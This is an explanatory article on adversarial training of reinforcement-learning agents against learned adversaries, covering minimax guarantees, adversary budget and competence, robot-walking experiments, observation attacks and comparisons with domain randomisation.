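# Adversarial training against a learned adversary: robustness, difficulty and instability

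## What is a learned adversary, and in what ways can it be strong?

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning system robust, meaning able to keep working when its inputs or surroundings differ from those in its training. The designer adds something to the training run that makes the system fail, and the system learns to cope with it. This addition may be a fixed collection of hard cases, or it may be a second learning system, with its own parameters, that is rewarded when the first one fails and so gets better at causing failures as training goes on. The second system is then called a learned adversary, and the first is called the protagonist. Researchers have trained such pairs in robot control and games, and more recently with language models, where they are usually called the attacker and the defender.

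*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains a simulated walking robot against a learned adversary. The robot is a flat, two-legged figure with seven rigid links and six motorised joints. The protagonist controls the joints and earns reward for walking forward, while the adversary applies a force to each foot and earns reward when the robot walks badly. No simulator matches the real world exactly, and differences such as ice underfoot or extra weight in the torso act on the robot much as an unexpected force would. Pinto and colleagues therefore reasoned that a robot able to walk through well-aimed pushes should also cope with floors and loads it had never encountered.

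### The terms of the game

A policy is the rule by which a player turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities from which the simulator draws an action. In the walking example each policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. At every time step both networks receive the same 17 numbers, the robot's joint angles and velocities. Each network outputs an action, and the simulator computes the next state and a reward. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

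J(μ, ν) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here μ is the protagonist's policy, ν is the adversary's policy, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the randomness in both policies and the simulator. Because J depends on both policies, each player's best policy depends on the other's.

A common way to improve a policy is the policy gradient. The training program runs many episodes with the current network, notes which actions led to better results than usual, and shifts the network's parameters θ so that those actions become more probable. The direction of the shift is the average, over the states and actions that came up, of

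A(s, a) · ∇θ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The quantity A(s, a), the advantage, is the expected return after that action minus the average return from that state. The method needs no equations for the robot's physics, only recorded episodes. It does need some difference between outcomes: if every action ends in the same fall, the advantage is zero everywhere and the parameters stay where they are.

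In Pinto and colleagues' game the adversary's reward at each step is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. Such a game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the single number J then describes the whole contest. A toy version makes the remaining terms concrete. Suppose the robot can only brace against a push from the left or against one from the right, and the adversary can only push from one of those sides. The robot's returns, chosen for easy arithmetic, are these:

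| | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot braces left | 10 | 2 |
| Robot braces right | 2 | 10 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against one given opponent. If the adversary always pushes from the left, the robot's best response is to brace left, which gives a return of 10. A minimax policy is the one with the best worst-case result over all allowed adversaries. Always bracing on the same side has a worst case of 2, while choosing the side with a fair coin toss averages 6 whatever the adversary does, so the coin toss is the minimax policy. If the adversary also chooses its side with a fair coin toss, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

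Nash equilibrium treats the two choices as simultaneous. In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player, the leader, commits first, and the other gives a best response to that commitment. The order can matter a great deal. A robot that must commit openly to one stance gets 2, and if instead the adversary must commit openly to one push, the robot gets 10. The gap closes when the leader may commit to a coin toss whose outcome stays hidden, since both orders of play then give 6. For zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, recall, at least one Nash equilibrium always exists, and there the two orders agree:

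max over μ of min over ν of J = min over ν of max over μ of J

That guarantee applies to the full set of randomised policies. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them, and within this smaller set an equilibrium may not exist and the order of play may matter again.

### Noise, written rules and learned adversaries

Random disturbances are the simplest to train or test against. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with a four-legged robot, ANYmal, and list several standard tests of this kind, including a constant push drawn at random, a new random push every two seconds, and maximum-force pushes in random directions. Engineers also randomise the simulator's settings, noise and disturbances during training, which is called domain randomisation. None of these random choices depends on what the robot is doing at the time. If a robot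 is vulnerable only for a moment in each stride, and only from one side, random pushes will mostly miss the weakness.

A written rule can aim better. The standard example, projected gradient descent, comes from image classification, where the attack alters the pixels of a picture by amounts that a person would hardly notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the classifier's loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as a network with parameters θ does worse on picture x with true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the error larger. The attack moves every pixel a small step η in that direction. If a pixel has strayed further than a limit ε from its original value, the attack brings it back to the limit, and then the cycle repeats:

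x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

The symbol Π denotes projection back into the allowed set. The attack starts from scratch on each picture. It is fixed in the sense that its rule never learns, but its output changes during training because the rule uses the network's current gradients. Mądry and colleagues' setting is also a leader-and-follower game, in which the classifier commits to its parameters and the attack responds to them.

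A learned adversary, by contrast, has parameters that retain what it learned in earlier episodes. In a demonstration by Shi and colleagues, a network with the same observations as the robot's own controller outputs a horizontal push on the robot's body at every control step. It receives a penalty for each step in which the robot has not failed, and small bonuses for tilting the body, shaking it and driving the joints past their torque limits. Because the reward covers a whole sequence of steps, such a network can learn a push that does little by itself but leaves the robot badly placed for the next one. It needs no gradients from the simulator. However, it learned its behaviour against earlier versions of the protagonist, and only further training brings that behaviour up to date.

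An adversary that stops learning becomes a fixed attack, and a protagonist trained against it could overfit to its actions. To avoid this, Pinto and colleagues train the two in turns, each against the latest version of the other.

### Budget, competence and objective

Papers in this field use "stronger" in different ways. Pinto and colleagues mean an adversary that can apply more force, while Mądry and colleagues mean an attack that searches more thoroughly within the same limits. A finding about one kind of strength may not hold for the other, so it helps to distinguish three quantities.

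An adversary's budget is the set of actions it is allowed to take. If an adversary always finds the most damaging push within its limit, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's, then raising the limit from 10 newtons to 100 changes only its budget. At a limit of zero, the game becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues point out that at an absurdly high limit, the adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing its task. Shi and colleagues capped their pushes at 100 newtons along each axis, enough to accelerate a free 50-kilogram body at 2 metres per second squared. They give 10,000 newtons on a robot of that weight as an example of an attack too unrealistic to be very informative. A budget can also restrict the direction of the pushes. In the same demonstration, they first allowed sideways pushes in only one direction and retrained the robot against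 them. When they then let a new adversary push both ways, the robot fell again, and the adversary tended to use the direction that the first budget had ruled out.

Competence is how close the adversary comes to the most damaging action within its budget. Mądry and colleagues compare two attacks with the same pixel limit ε and the same loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε along the signs of the gradient at the original picture. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each, which makes it more powerful. To look for more damaging perturbations, they restarted the many-step attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence about attacks that rely on gradients, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out a rare, far worse perturbation.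 In general, competence can be measured only against the best attack found so far, not against the true worst case. An adversary can also have a large budget but little competence. Shi and colleagues' random pushes of maximum force, for example, use the whole budget without being aimed.

A learned adversary's competence can be adjusted without changing the forces available to it. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) give the adversary a temperature τ and let it choose each action with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the return the protagonist would get if the adversary took that action. In the toy game, against a robot that braces left, the adversary picks the damaging push from the right about 73 per cent of the time at τ = 8 and about 98 per cent at τ = 2. A very high temperature gives random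 pushes, and a temperature near zero gives the best response.

An adversary's objective is what it is rewarded for. Two adversaries can have the same 100-newton limit and be equally good at maximizing their rewards, yet have different objectives. One might receive the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed, while the other is rewarded only when the robot falls. Shi and colleagues chose the second kind of reward because a walking robot's own reward depends mostly on performance, such as how accurately it tracks the commanded speed. An adversary can do well at lowering that reward by making the robot slow or erratic, without ever causing the fall that engineers most need to prevent.

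An objective can also restrain the adversary. Wu and colleagues use

r_adversary = −( r_protagonist + R(s) )

where R(s) is a risk score that rises when, for instance, the robot's torso sinks below a threshold height. A robot already on the point of falling costs the adversary reward, so the adversary has reason to attack less in such states and more in safe ones. The game is no longer zero-sum, even though the adversary's available forces can stay exactly as they were.

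The three quantities are separate by definition, but a designer can often get a similar effect through more than one of them. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a hard budget, which limits the number of time steps in which the adversary may disturb a humanoid robot's sensor readings and motor commands. It then replaces this limit with a penalty of λ, subtracted from the adversary's reward for every step in which it attacks. Raising the penalty has a similar effect to shrinking the budget. The temperature used by Reddi and colleagues is also part of the objective, where it rewards randomness, but it affects the adversary's competence. A comparison between two training methods is therefore easy to misread unless it reports all three quantities.

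### Where the idea came from

Control engineers treated disturbance as an opponent long before anyone trained neural networks against one. H-infinity control is a theory for designing controllers that tolerate errors in their model of a machine. The designer represents those errors as an unknown disturbance w, and the controller must keep the system's error z small relative to w, whatever form w takes. This is equivalent to a game in which the controller minimizes the running total of z² − c·w² and the disturbance maximizes it. The constant c sets a penalty on disturbance, whereas Pinto and colleagues later used a cap.

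Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied the game to learning systems, with an "actor" that controls a pendulum and a "disturber" that learns the worst interference. In a simplified linear version, both learned policies came close to the analytic solution from H-infinity theory. In the full task, the controller had to swing the pendulum upright and hold it there. They trained with a weight of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested with 3 kilograms and 0.3. The robust controller still succeeded and a standard one failed, although the standard controller had needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. They also noted that the game has no usable solution if the penalty on disturbance is too low.

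A separate line of work began in simulated evolution. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) searched for short sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-exchange steps that put any 16 numbers in order. When he tested a population of 65,536 candidates on randomly sampled cases, progress stalled, partly because nearly all viable candidates soon passed most of the tests, which made it hard to tell which were better. The best network had 65 exchanges. Hillis then let the tests evolve too, as "parasites" of 10 to 20 cases each, and scored each parasite by how many of its cases the network paired with it failed. This produced a network with 61 exchanges, one more than the best then known. The parasites were like other learned adversaries, except that they learned by selection and mutation instead of gradients.

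Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, made training two neural networks against each other common practice. One network, the generator G, turns random numbers z into artificial data such as pictures. The other, the discriminator D, receives a picture and outputs the probability that it is real. Each has a loss, the number that its training tries to reduce. The discriminator's loss is high when it takes real pictures for artificial ones or the reverse, and in the simplest version the generator's loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed. The two therefore play a zero-sum game over

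V = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers, with x standing for real pictures. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks, the minimax version is of interest mostly because it is easy to analyse, and the game reaches its equilibrium if each player can adjust its whole input-to-output function directly. Real training adjusts a finite set of parameters instead, and the proof does not extend to that case.

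Generative adversarial networks are designed to produce convincing data, and neither network in the pair becomes robust in the sense that the walking robot does. They matter for robustness because they are the most familiar case of two networks that learn by gradients from each other's failures, and much of the mathematics of why such training can cycle or collapse was developed by studying them.

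## What does the minimax game promise, and what did the first experiments find?

### A lower bound on the return

Training against a learned adversary can support a guarantee about disturbances that never came up in training. Suppose a run has ended with a protagonist μ and an adversary ν. The adversary may have missed some weaknesses, so let e be a limit on how much further any other adversary with the same budget could lower μ's expected return. In other words, ν is within e of a best response to μ:

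min over ν′ of J(μ, ν′) ≥ J(μ, ν) − e

Here ν′ ranges over all adversaries that the budget allows. The return against any one of them is at least the minimum over all of them, and therefore

J(μ, ν′) ≥ J(μ, ν) − e for every allowed ν′

If a walking robot averages 3,000 against its training adversary and e is 200, it averages at least 2,800 against random pushes, no pushes, and opponents not yet trained, as long as they stay within the budget.

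In the toy game of left and right pushes, a robot that always braces left has a training return of 10 against an adversary that always pushes from the left. A push from the right would give 2, so the guaranteed return is 2 and e is 8. If the adversary instead pushes from the right 73 per cent of the time, as it does under Reddi and colleagues' rule at a temperature of 8, the training return falls to about 4.2 and e to about 2.2, while the guaranteed return is still 2. For a given policy, a more competent adversary brings the training return closer to the worst case without changing the worst case itself, so the designer is less likely to mistake a fragile policy for a robust one.

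A small e is not enough to make a policy good. A robot that lies on the ground and earns nothing has an e of zero, since no push can make it do worse. To show that a policy is close to minimax, the protagonist must also be near its own best response. If no other policy could gain more than d against ν, then

min over ν′ of J(μ, ν′) ≥ J(μ, ν) − e ≥ max over μ′ of J(μ′, ν) − d − e ≥ V − d − e

where V is the minimax value, the best worst-case return that any policy can achieve. The last step holds because facing one particular adversary is never harder than facing the worst one. When d and e are both zero, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Nothing in the derivation shows that training will find such a pair, and co-training can cycle or diverge instead.

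The guarantee covers only disturbances that the adversary could have produced, which can exclude even simple changes to the robot's body. An extra mass Δm in the torso acts on the rest of the robot roughly as a force Δm(g − a), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is the torso's acceleration. For one kilogram on a robot standing still, that is about 10 newtons downwards, applied at the torso. An adversary that can push only on the feet cannot reproduce this force exactly, so the guarantee does not cover a heavier torso, and only testing can show whether the robot copes with one. The same is true of a faulty sensor or a delayed motor command.

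The size of e is usually unknown as well, since it depends on the true best response to μ. A designer can freeze the protagonist and train a new adversary against it. If the return then drops from 3,000 to 2,500, e must be at least 500. If it does not drop, either e is small or training failed to find a strong adversary. The guarantee requires an upper bound on e, and these tests can give only a lower bound.

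Finally, J is an average over episodes. If the highest possible return is 3,000 and the guaranteed average is 2,800, as many as one episode in fifteen could still have a return of zero. That guarantee may be too weak for a robot that breaks when it falls.

### Forces on simulated robots

Pinto and colleagues came to the game from a concern with bad cases. A policy has a different expected return for each version of the physics, such as a lighter torso or a more slippery floor. Ordinary training on many versions maximizes the mean of these returns, and a policy with a good mean can still fail in a large share of versions. They wanted to maximize the conditional value at risk instead, which is the mean over only the worst fraction α of the cases:

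CVaR = E[ ρ | ρ ≤ Q(α) ]

where ρ is the return and Q(α) is the value below which a fraction α of the returns lie. An earlier method sampled many masses and friction coefficients and trained on the worst of them, but this requires a list of everything that might vary. Pinto and colleagues considered a complete list infeasible and used an adversary to generate the bad cases. The largest force it may apply takes over the role of α, since a stronger adversary drags the protagonist into worse cases. The correspondence is loose, because they give no formula that converts a force limit into a percentile.

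"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" used five standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The adversary's action is a list of force components at points the designers chose in advance, so that they could use their knowledge of the robot's weak spots. The paper also argues that an adversary in a simulator can have powers the protagonist lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction, although in these experiments it only applied forces.

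Training starts with random parameters for both networks and then repeats two phases. In the first, the program freezes the adversary's parameters and runs a batch of episodes with both players acting. It records the states and the protagonist's actions and rewards, and uses them to improve the protagonist. After a set number of updates, it freezes the protagonist, runs new episodes, and improves the adversary on the same kind of record with the sign of the reward reversed. The frozen player is part of the environment during each phase, so each phase is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem and needs no special game-solving method. Both players learn with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update may change the policy.

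The baseline was the same method without an adversary. For every task they trained 50 policies per method from different random starting points, with 100 iterations for the pendulum and 500 for the rest. The returns below are those of the best policy from each method, tested without any disturbance, with one standard deviation:

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Baseline | With learned adversary |
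|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole balanced on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer, a three-link body in thick fluid | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2D, a two-legged walker | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

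With the adversary, the best policies scored 7 or 8 per cent higher on two tasks and about 1 per cent lower on two others. The averages over all 50 policies showed a clearer benefit. They were higher on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved, and results on Hopper also varied much less from run to run. The adversary therefore seems to have made bad runs rarer on Swimmer and Hopper without raising the best result.

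The minimax argument gives no reason to expect a gain in undisturbed conditions. The baseline is trained to maximize the return that this test measures, so a policy can beat it only if the baseline's training stopped short of the best policy. That is plausible here, since Pinto and colleagues report that only a small fraction of ordinary runs on Walker2D produce a stable walk. An adversary that keeps knocking the robot into unfamiliar positions may help it escape a poor gait. But this is a benefit for exploration, and a better ordinary training method could remove the advantage.

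Pinto and colleagues tested robustness in two ways. First, they froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it, which is the check on e described above. Policies that had trained with an adversary kept more of their return than the baseline policies did. Pinto and colleagues note that these policies had already trained on similar adversaries. Second, they changed the physics and applied no adversary. They varied the mass of the pendulum, or of the torso for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, and also varied the friction for those three robots. The baseline's return fell sharply when friction moved away from its training value, and the adversarially trained policies held up better. When mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the adversarially trained policies did better for most combinations. The paper presents all these results as plots, without a table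 of returns.

The results under changed mass are more interesting, because on Hopper and Walker2D the adversary had pushed only on the feet. It could not make the torso heavier, so the bound gave no reason to expect the policies to succeed when the torso was. The policies must have learned something more general than how to respond to particular pushes.

Some of the adversary's behaviour was easy to interpret. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay underneath. Pushing against the motion would have been less harmful, since the cart could have recovered by slowing down. On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally while the foot was in the air and upward while it was on the ground, which reduced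 the foot's grip. These pushes were well timed, but the 2017 experiments compared the learned adversary only with no disturbance, so they could not separate the effect of well-chosen pushes from the effect of being pushed at all.

### An adversary that corrupts observations

A robot can also fail because it misperceives the world, even when the world has not changed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, studied an adversary that leaves the true state s alone and gives the protagonist a false report ŝ. The adversary's budget ε limits how far each number in the report can be from its true value. Noise in a car's satellite position is similar, since it does not move the car.

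Such attacks can exploit an agent's reliance on accurate observations, as well as the quirks of neural networks that let changes of a few pixels fool an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a small grid with a target and several traps. The protagonist had no neural network and followed a route from a table that was exactly optimal for an agent that knows its position. An adversary that could misreport the protagonist's position by a single cell made it walk into a trap over and over.

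The most damaging adversary of this kind can be learned in the same way as a walking policy. The reason is that a frozen protagonist has a fixed reaction to every report. Let π(a | ŝ) be the probability that it takes action a after the report ŝ, and let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the simulator then moves from s to s′. From the adversary's side, sending the report ŝ in state s leads to s′ with probability

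p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

When the protagonist's policy π is fixed, the next state and the adversary's expected reward depend only on the current state and the adversary's current action. The adversary therefore faces a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. Under mild assumptions, such a process always has an optimal policy. Because the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, its optimal policy is the worst possible attack on π.

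In practice, the adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change Δ. The program adds Δ to the state and clips the result to the budget. The protagonist acts on this altered state, and the simulator returns a new state and a reward r. The program stores the state, the change, the new state and −r, and updates the adversary's parameters after enough episodes. Training the adversary this way requires no access to the inside of the protagonist's network. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for these trained networks because deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee finding the optimum. They had a way to make e in the bound small, but they could not prove how small it was.

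The learned attack did far more damage than the alternatives. On Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, a protagonist with ordinary training had an average score of 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 under random noise within the budget. The strongest earlier attack reduced the average to 268. The learned attack reduced it to −872, because the robot walked away from its goal. On HalfCheetah, the averages in the same order were 7,117, 5,486, 489 and −660. Testing with random noise alone would have made either robot look fairly robust.

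Training a protagonist to resist such attacks is harder than training the attack, because even when the observation adversary is fixed, the protagonist cannot observe the true state, and its best action can depend on its earlier observations and actions. A fixed force adversary leaves the true state visible, so the protagonist has an ordinary problem to solve. On the grid, Zhang and colleagues used a specialised solver for problems with a hidden state to find a policy with eight internal memory states, which avoided nearly all of the damage. The walking robots are far too complex for such solvers, so the researchers gave the protagonist a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next.

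They then trained both sides in turns, with one update for each before the other moved. For comparison they also trained some protagonists against a fixed, gradient-based attack and others with a smoothness penalty, which discourages the network from changing its action when the report changes slightly. The table gives average returns without an attack, followed by returns under the most damaging of six types of attack, a search that involved hundreds of separate adversaries:

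| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| Fixed attack | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 5241 / 447 | 3469 / −672 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
| Memory only | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5609 / −886 | 5696 / −513 |
| Learned adversary | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
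| Learned adversary, memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
| Learned adversary, memory, penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

Against the strongest attacks, training on the fixed attack was little better than ordinary training, and on two of the four robots it was worse. Training against a learned adversary helped on all four. Memory without an adversary did little, but the most robust protagonist in every column combined memory with the learned adversary and the smoothness penalty. This fits the idea that bad routes and fragile networks are separate weaknesses.

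The learned adversary is less effective on its own. Zhang and colleagues write that it outperformed the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d even without memory, but their own table shows it doing worse on both. On Ant, whose observation consists of 111 numbers, it gave almost no protection until they added the penalty. A stronger penalty was not enough by itself either. On Hopper, it never matched adversarial training, and at the highest setting the return without any attack dropped to 1,436, an example of a conservative policy.

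These numbers describe only typical runs. For each setting, the researchers trained 21 protagonists, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness, so about half were less robust than the one reported. Results also varied widely between episodes. On HalfCheetah, the protagonist with a learned adversary and memory averaged 2,485 under attack, with a standard deviation of 1,488 over 50 episodes.

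### Random variation as the rival

Domain randomisation is the obvious alternative to a learned adversary, and neither Pinto's nor Zhang's experiments included it as a training method. Its objective is the mean return over simulator settings ξ that come from a distribution D:

maximize over μ: the average of J(μ, ξ), with ξ drawn from D

A policy that earns 3,000 in 99 of 100 equally likely settings and nothing in the other has a mean of 2,970 and a minimum of zero. Domain randomisation optimises the mean, so it puts little weight on fixing the bad setting, whereas a competent adversary would keep choosing that setting until the protagonist improved. Which approach is better depends on whether the bad setting occurs in reality. If it never does, training on it is wasted and may lower the return in the other 99.

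The theory does not clearly favour one approach. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), the known bounds on how much performance a policy loses between a randomised simulator and the real machine all assume at least that the number of possible actions is finite, whereas motor commands normally vary continuously. The minimax bound does not need this assumption, but only because e includes everything that is hard to establish.

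*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares how quickly robust control and domain randomisation improve with more data in the most tractable case in control theory, linear systems with a quadratic cost. It proves that the bound for robust control shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, whereas earlier proofs had shown only 1/√N. Domain randomisation still has the better bound once N is large. The paper conjectures that this gap is real and results from the caution built into robust control. Caution helps when data are scarce, because a robust controller can stabilise the system from a coarser estimate than a controller that treats its best estimate as exact.

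Randomising more widely also has drawbacks. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) trained several algorithms with no randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges. A wider range exposed the policy to more kinds of physics but made the task harder and left less experience of each kind. The best range depended on the task and the algorithm. According to *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), randomised training, too, tends to produce overly conservative policies when the physics or the rewards vary widely.

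Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, ran the comparison that was missing in 2017, though on small tasks. They trained controllers for a pendulum on a cart in several ways, with 20 random seeds for each. One group had no disturbance. A second had random masses, a third had random sideways forces on the pole, and a fourth had a learned adversary that followed Pinto's alternating scheme, with turns of 10 episodes. At test time they removed the adversary and applied either a constant force or a changed mass. The scores are costs, so lower is better:

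| Training | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Learned adversary | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |

On this task, the learned adversary made almost no difference compared with ordinary training. Training with random masses gave the best result under changed mass, as expected, since its training range covered every mass in the test. But it nearly doubled the cost under the force. That force was far outside the learned adversary's budget of 2.5, so the bound did not cover it.

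They repeated the experiment with two linked poles, a much less forgiving task in which a fall ends the episode with a penalty. Random forces were the best of the four when the test force was between 0 and 2, and in eight of nine mass combinations. The learned adversary overtook them at a force of 4, with a cost of 5.13. Random pushing therefore accounted for much of the benefit against mild disturbances, while aiming the pushes well began to help against severe ones. Even then, each of these controllers fell in more than half of the episodes.

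Lee and Lee also propose their own method, which changes the adversary's objective to the ratio of the protagonist's cost to the squared size of the pushes. A bigger push therefore raises the objective only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the square of the force. With two poles and a force of 4, the controller trained against this adversary had a cost of 2.63 and fell in only 8 per cent of episodes. Its advantage was statistically clear up to that force and marginal at 6, which was beyond the adversary's budget of 5. Averaged over the changed masses, it was not distinguishable from a controller trained with random forces, and with a single pole it had no significant advantage anywhere.

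Some of the gain with two poles probably comes from steadier learning. Ordinary training optimises the cost without disturbances, yet it reached a cost about 30 times as high as the new method's under those conditions. The baselines had evidently not finished learning the task, and a comparison with better-trained ones might give a different result.

In a larger benchmark, *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, on the same 220 altered versions of simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and scored it on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference results for each task. The robust methods as a group scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups got much worse as the changes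 grew.

In a closer study of different kinds of disturbance, domain randomisation did best when the physics changed or when sensing and commands were delayed. The version of Zhang and colleagues' method with the smoothness penalty did best when observations were corrupted, and also when actions were corrupted, which it was not designed for. The two methods use different underlying learning algorithms, and Chen and colleagues caution that the gains partly reflect the strength of those algorithms.

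The benchmark's changes in physics were mostly preset or random, such as gravity at 0.6 to 1.4 times its normal value, weaker motors, or a 60-newton push at regular intervals. Its attacks on observations followed a fixed gradient rule. Testing a policy against unaimed disturbances gives something close to the average performance that domain randomization maximizes, whereas the minimax game maximizes performance in the worst case. Measuring the worst case would require training a new adversary against each frozen policy, as Pinto's and Zhang's groups did. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about robustness to changed conditions, but weaker evidence about robustness to an intelligent opponent.

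Chen and colleagues also combined several disturbances, with ranges taken from published work on transfer to real robots. The observation-adversary method, the strongest they tested among those that learn by interacting with the simulator, fell below half of its undisturbed score. On the one-legged hopper, delays alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. An adversary that can only falsify readings within a set limit cannot delay commands, so training against it gives the robot no practice with delays.

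They then moved to more realistic simulations of a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and of an arm that opens a drawer. Under conditions outside its training range, a policy trained with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes, but every one of those episodes exceeded the allowed strain on the joints. A policy trained with a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the strain limit in 84 per cent of episodes. Evidently, a policy can maintain its return under unfamiliar conditions and still damage the arm if the return doesn't account for strain.

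### Physical robots

*Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy* (2025) describes domain randomisation as widely used to train legged-robot policies that go from the simulator to the real machine without further learning. Its popularity is understandable because it needs no second network or alternating training, and its random draws cannot go out of date as the protagonist improves.

Randomised training does need someone to choose what to vary, and hardware tests often reveal what the first choice left out. *HuMBLE* (2026) used randomised training for two humanoids, the Atlas R1 and the Unitree G1. The Atlas has an ankle mechanism that tends to stick, so its training included random joint friction. In the first trials of the final policy on the G1, the ankles behaved too stiffly, so the team added random roughness to the simulated ground. They introduced it only after the midpoint of one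 training phase, so that the robot could first learn its style of movement on a flat floor. An adversary automates this process of finding a failure, adding the conditions that expose it, and training again. The engineers were slower, but they could see failures that their simulator did not produce.

An adversary in the same simulator could have found those failures only if its budget allowed something equivalent to them. Domain randomisation is limited in the same way by its ranges. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Domain Randomization* that policies get worse when a payload or floor lies outside the range used in training. They therefore fit a learned model of the robot's dynamics to the conditions it actually meets and train the policy on that model. They tested this method on two-legged walking with a payload of up to 80 per cent of the robot's weight and on an oily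 surface.

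## What happens when the adversary is too strong?

The minimax guarantee covers only disturbances within the adversary's budget, which gives designers a reason to set the budget high. A high budget can cause two different problems. Training may find the policy with the best worst-case performance, but that policy may be useless. Or a good policy may exist, but the protagonist loses so often in training that its experience gives it no signal for finding that policy. Both problems produce a robot that does not walk, but they require different remedies.

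### When standing still is the minimax policy

Suppose a robot can follow one of three policies and the adversary can choose one of three pushes, with these invented returns:

| | No push | Light push | Heavy push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk fast | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Walk carefully | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Stand still | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no pushes in the budget, the robot should walk fast and earn 10. If the adversary can choose between no push and a light one, the worst cases are 2 for walking fast, 6 for walking carefully and 1 for standing still, so careful walking is the minimax policy. Choosing at random does not improve on it, because any chance of doing something else lowers the return under a light push. Adding the heavy push changes the worst cases to 0, 0 and 1, so the minimax policy is now to stand still. Standing still earns 6 less than careful walking when there is no push, 5 less under a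 light push and 1 more under a heavy push.

Better optimisation cannot fix this, because the problem is the objective the designer chose. A larger network, a longer training run or a more competent adversary would only make it more certain that the robot ends up standing still. The guarantee still holds, since the robot earns at least 1 whatever the adversary does.

Whether the trade is sensible depends on how often heavy pushes occur, which is not part of the minimax criterion. If a share h of episodes brings a heavy push and the rest bring a light one, careful walking averages 6(1 − h) and standing still averages 1. Standing still is therefore better only if more than five episodes in six bring a heavy push, so it is a poor choice for a designer who expects one in a thousand.

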